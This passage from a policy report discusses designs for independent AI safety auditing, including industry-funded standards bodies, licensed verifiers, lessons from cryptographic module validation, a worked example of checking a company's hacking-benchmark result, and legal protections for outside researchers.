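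### Alternatives with more industry control

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that, like the clearinghouse, would draw on companies' money. It might attract technical staff whom the government can't afford. But even an excellent standard wouldn't stop a company from picking the most lenient auditor to apply it. Taylor, who proposed the public tier of CAISI evaluations, also fears that such a body would come to share the outlook of the companies that pay for it.

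In finance, private bodies take the lead in writing accounting and auditing standards, while regulators contribute and supervise. NTIA judged that structure relatively effective, though not beyond criticism. An industry-funded AI body could work similarly if a public authority had to approve its standards and no funder could veto them. Public approval matters because the companies would be paying for the rules used to judge them.

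Tech Policy Press published a plan for a pooled fund that would pay for independent assessments. An independent non-profit would manage the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would have to show experience of red teaming and good internal security. Having the non-profit hold the money would reduce the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors pool resources.

*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by the advocacy organisation Fathom, promotes licensed verifiers that compete for business. The government would set the safety outcomes, the verifiers would check whether systems met them, and companies that took part would gain a trusted label and "legal clarity". Competition could lower prices and improve methods, but it could also reward the verifier that approves the most systems. The licensing authority would therefore need to inspect the verifiers' work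 and withdraw licences from lax ones.

### How accredited laboratories check cryptography

The federal government has used private laboratories to check security products since 1995, through the Cryptographic Module Validation Program. A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that carries out encryption. NIST runs the programme with Canada's cybersecurity agency:

1. NIST publishes the security standard, now FIPS 140-3, and accredits laboratories to test against it.
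2. A vendor chooses an accredited laboratory and pays it.
3. The laboratory tests the module and sends its report to the government.
4. Government reviewers examine the report and question the laboratory if necessary. If they are satisfied, they issue a certificate, and NIST adds the module to a public list.

Here too the vendor picks and pays the tester, but the conflict of interest does less damage than it would under the accord. The laboratory applies published requirements, the government reviews its work, and a careless laboratory can lose its accreditation. A laboratory is also barred from testing a module it helped design. Vendors take part because federal agencies must use validated modules to encrypt sensitive information.

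The programme has drawbacks that would be worse for AI. Vendors have sometimes waited more than a year for a certificate, and an AI developer may replace its model several times in that time. Each certificate also applies only to a specific version, and AI companies update their products often.

Encryption is also easier to check than a company's safety controls. For a given key and message, an encryption algorithm has one correct output, so a laboratory can feed in known inputs and compare the results. Safety controls have no such set of correct outputs. The nearest equivalent is a public model whose score a federal laboratory has already measured.

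### A worked example: checking a company's hacking test

Under the accord, companies must monitor their models' abilities in areas such as cybersecurity. A hypothetical company strengthens a model's safeguards whenever the model solves at least 60% of the tasks in CTF-Archive, a public set of hacking challenges. The company reports that its latest unreleased model scored 52%, so it did not strengthen the safeguards. An auditor wants to know whether this control works.

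CAISI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% on the 285-task CTF-Archive. To reproduce this result, the auditor downloads the same version of the model and runs it through the company's own testing software, using CAISI's settings and two attempts per task. The model averages 30.0%, which is 9.3 points below CAISI's score.

To decide whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor looks at how much results vary between attempts. The tasks are the same, so differences in their difficulty don't matter. Suppose the two attempts gave different outcomes on 20% of the tasks. The average variance between attempts is half of that, 0.10. If CAISI made one attempt per task, the standard error of the difference is

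√(0.10/285 + 0.10/(2 × 285)) ≈ 0.023

The 95% margin is therefore about 4.5 points, and chance is a poor explanation for a gap of 9.3.

The auditor finds the fault by reading the transcripts. The company's software stops each agent after 50 messages, often in the middle of a promising attack. Without this limit, GLM-5.2 averages 37.5%, which is 1.8 points below CAISI's figure and well within the margin.

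When the auditor tests the client's unreleased model, it now scores 66%. Even if the auditor treats the 285 tasks as a sample of similar challenges, with a 95% margin of error of 5.5 points, the whole range of 60.5% to 71.5% is above the company's threshold. The company should have raised its safeguards. The auditor reports that the control failed because the earlier test underestimated the model.

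Without the federal result, the auditor would have had to argue with the company about whether 50 messages were enough. The reference score shows that the limit lowered a known model's performance. It can't prove that the repaired software draws out the client model's full ability, since that model may need different tools or instructions, so 66% is best treated as a minimum. The client's model may also have memorised some of the public challenges, which would inflate its score, but for a safety threshold it is better to overestimate ability than to underestimate it.

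The method depends on public tasks, public weights and a detailed description of the test. It wouldn't work with AITE, because NIST keeps the test data private. An auditor could ask NIST to run the client's model there, but couldn't run the reference test independently. The same is true of CAISI's private PortBench and the NSA's classified benchmark.

Reproducing the reference result would be fairly cheap. Running 570 attempts of 10 million tokens each would cost about $2,600 at the British institute's price for GLM-5.2, which is $46 per 100 million tokens. Access to the company's software and its unreleased model would be much harder to get.

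### What advocates and academics still lack

The accord gives access only to the auditors that companies select, so a university laboratory or civil rights group gets nothing from it directly. The first agreements mostly concern dangerous capabilities and models that work against their developers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. For example, an audit could find all of a company's cybersecurity controls in order even though the company's model gave women worse job recommendations.

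European rules go further on access. According to Fortune (2026), under the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act, developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" need to give external evaluators free access for testing. This helps only those who qualify as evaluators. In the United States, an outsider can usually test a closed model only as an ordinary customer, with the filters on and no view of the training data. This access is enough to measure whether a chatbot treats groups differently, but not to find out why.

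Outsiders also need money for computing. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest at least $200 million a year. A thousandth of that, $200,000, would pay for about 2,350 of the long hacking runs that the British institute priced at $85 each. A pooled fund could reserve part of its budget for academics and advocacy groups and let them choose their own questions.

Legal protection may matter even more, because a researcher who tries to break a model's safeguards often violates the company's terms of use. The company can then close the account or sue for breach of contract. Depending on the method, the researcher may also face claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, or under copyright law's ban on bypassing technical protections.

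The Justice Department has told prosecutors since 2022 not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing. It was also written for research into security flaws, so someone who creates 200 accounts under different names to test a chatbot for racial bias can't be sure it covers them.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a targeted safe harbour, a rule that shields people who test systems in good faith and follow established practices. It could require researchers to use no more personal data than necessary and to tell the company about dangerous flaws before publishing them. They also warn against creating a gap in liability. A rule that protected every auditor from every claim would also protect one that carelessly approved a dangerous system, leaving injured people with nobody to sue.

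A safe harbour from lawsuits wouldn't stop companies from suspending researchers' accounts. Companies would also have to promise not to suspend accounts for good-faith testing, and to let researchers appeal to someone outside the team whose product they had criticised. The White House could have included these promises in the accord with little burden, since companies wouldn't have to reveal their models' parameters or other trade secrets.
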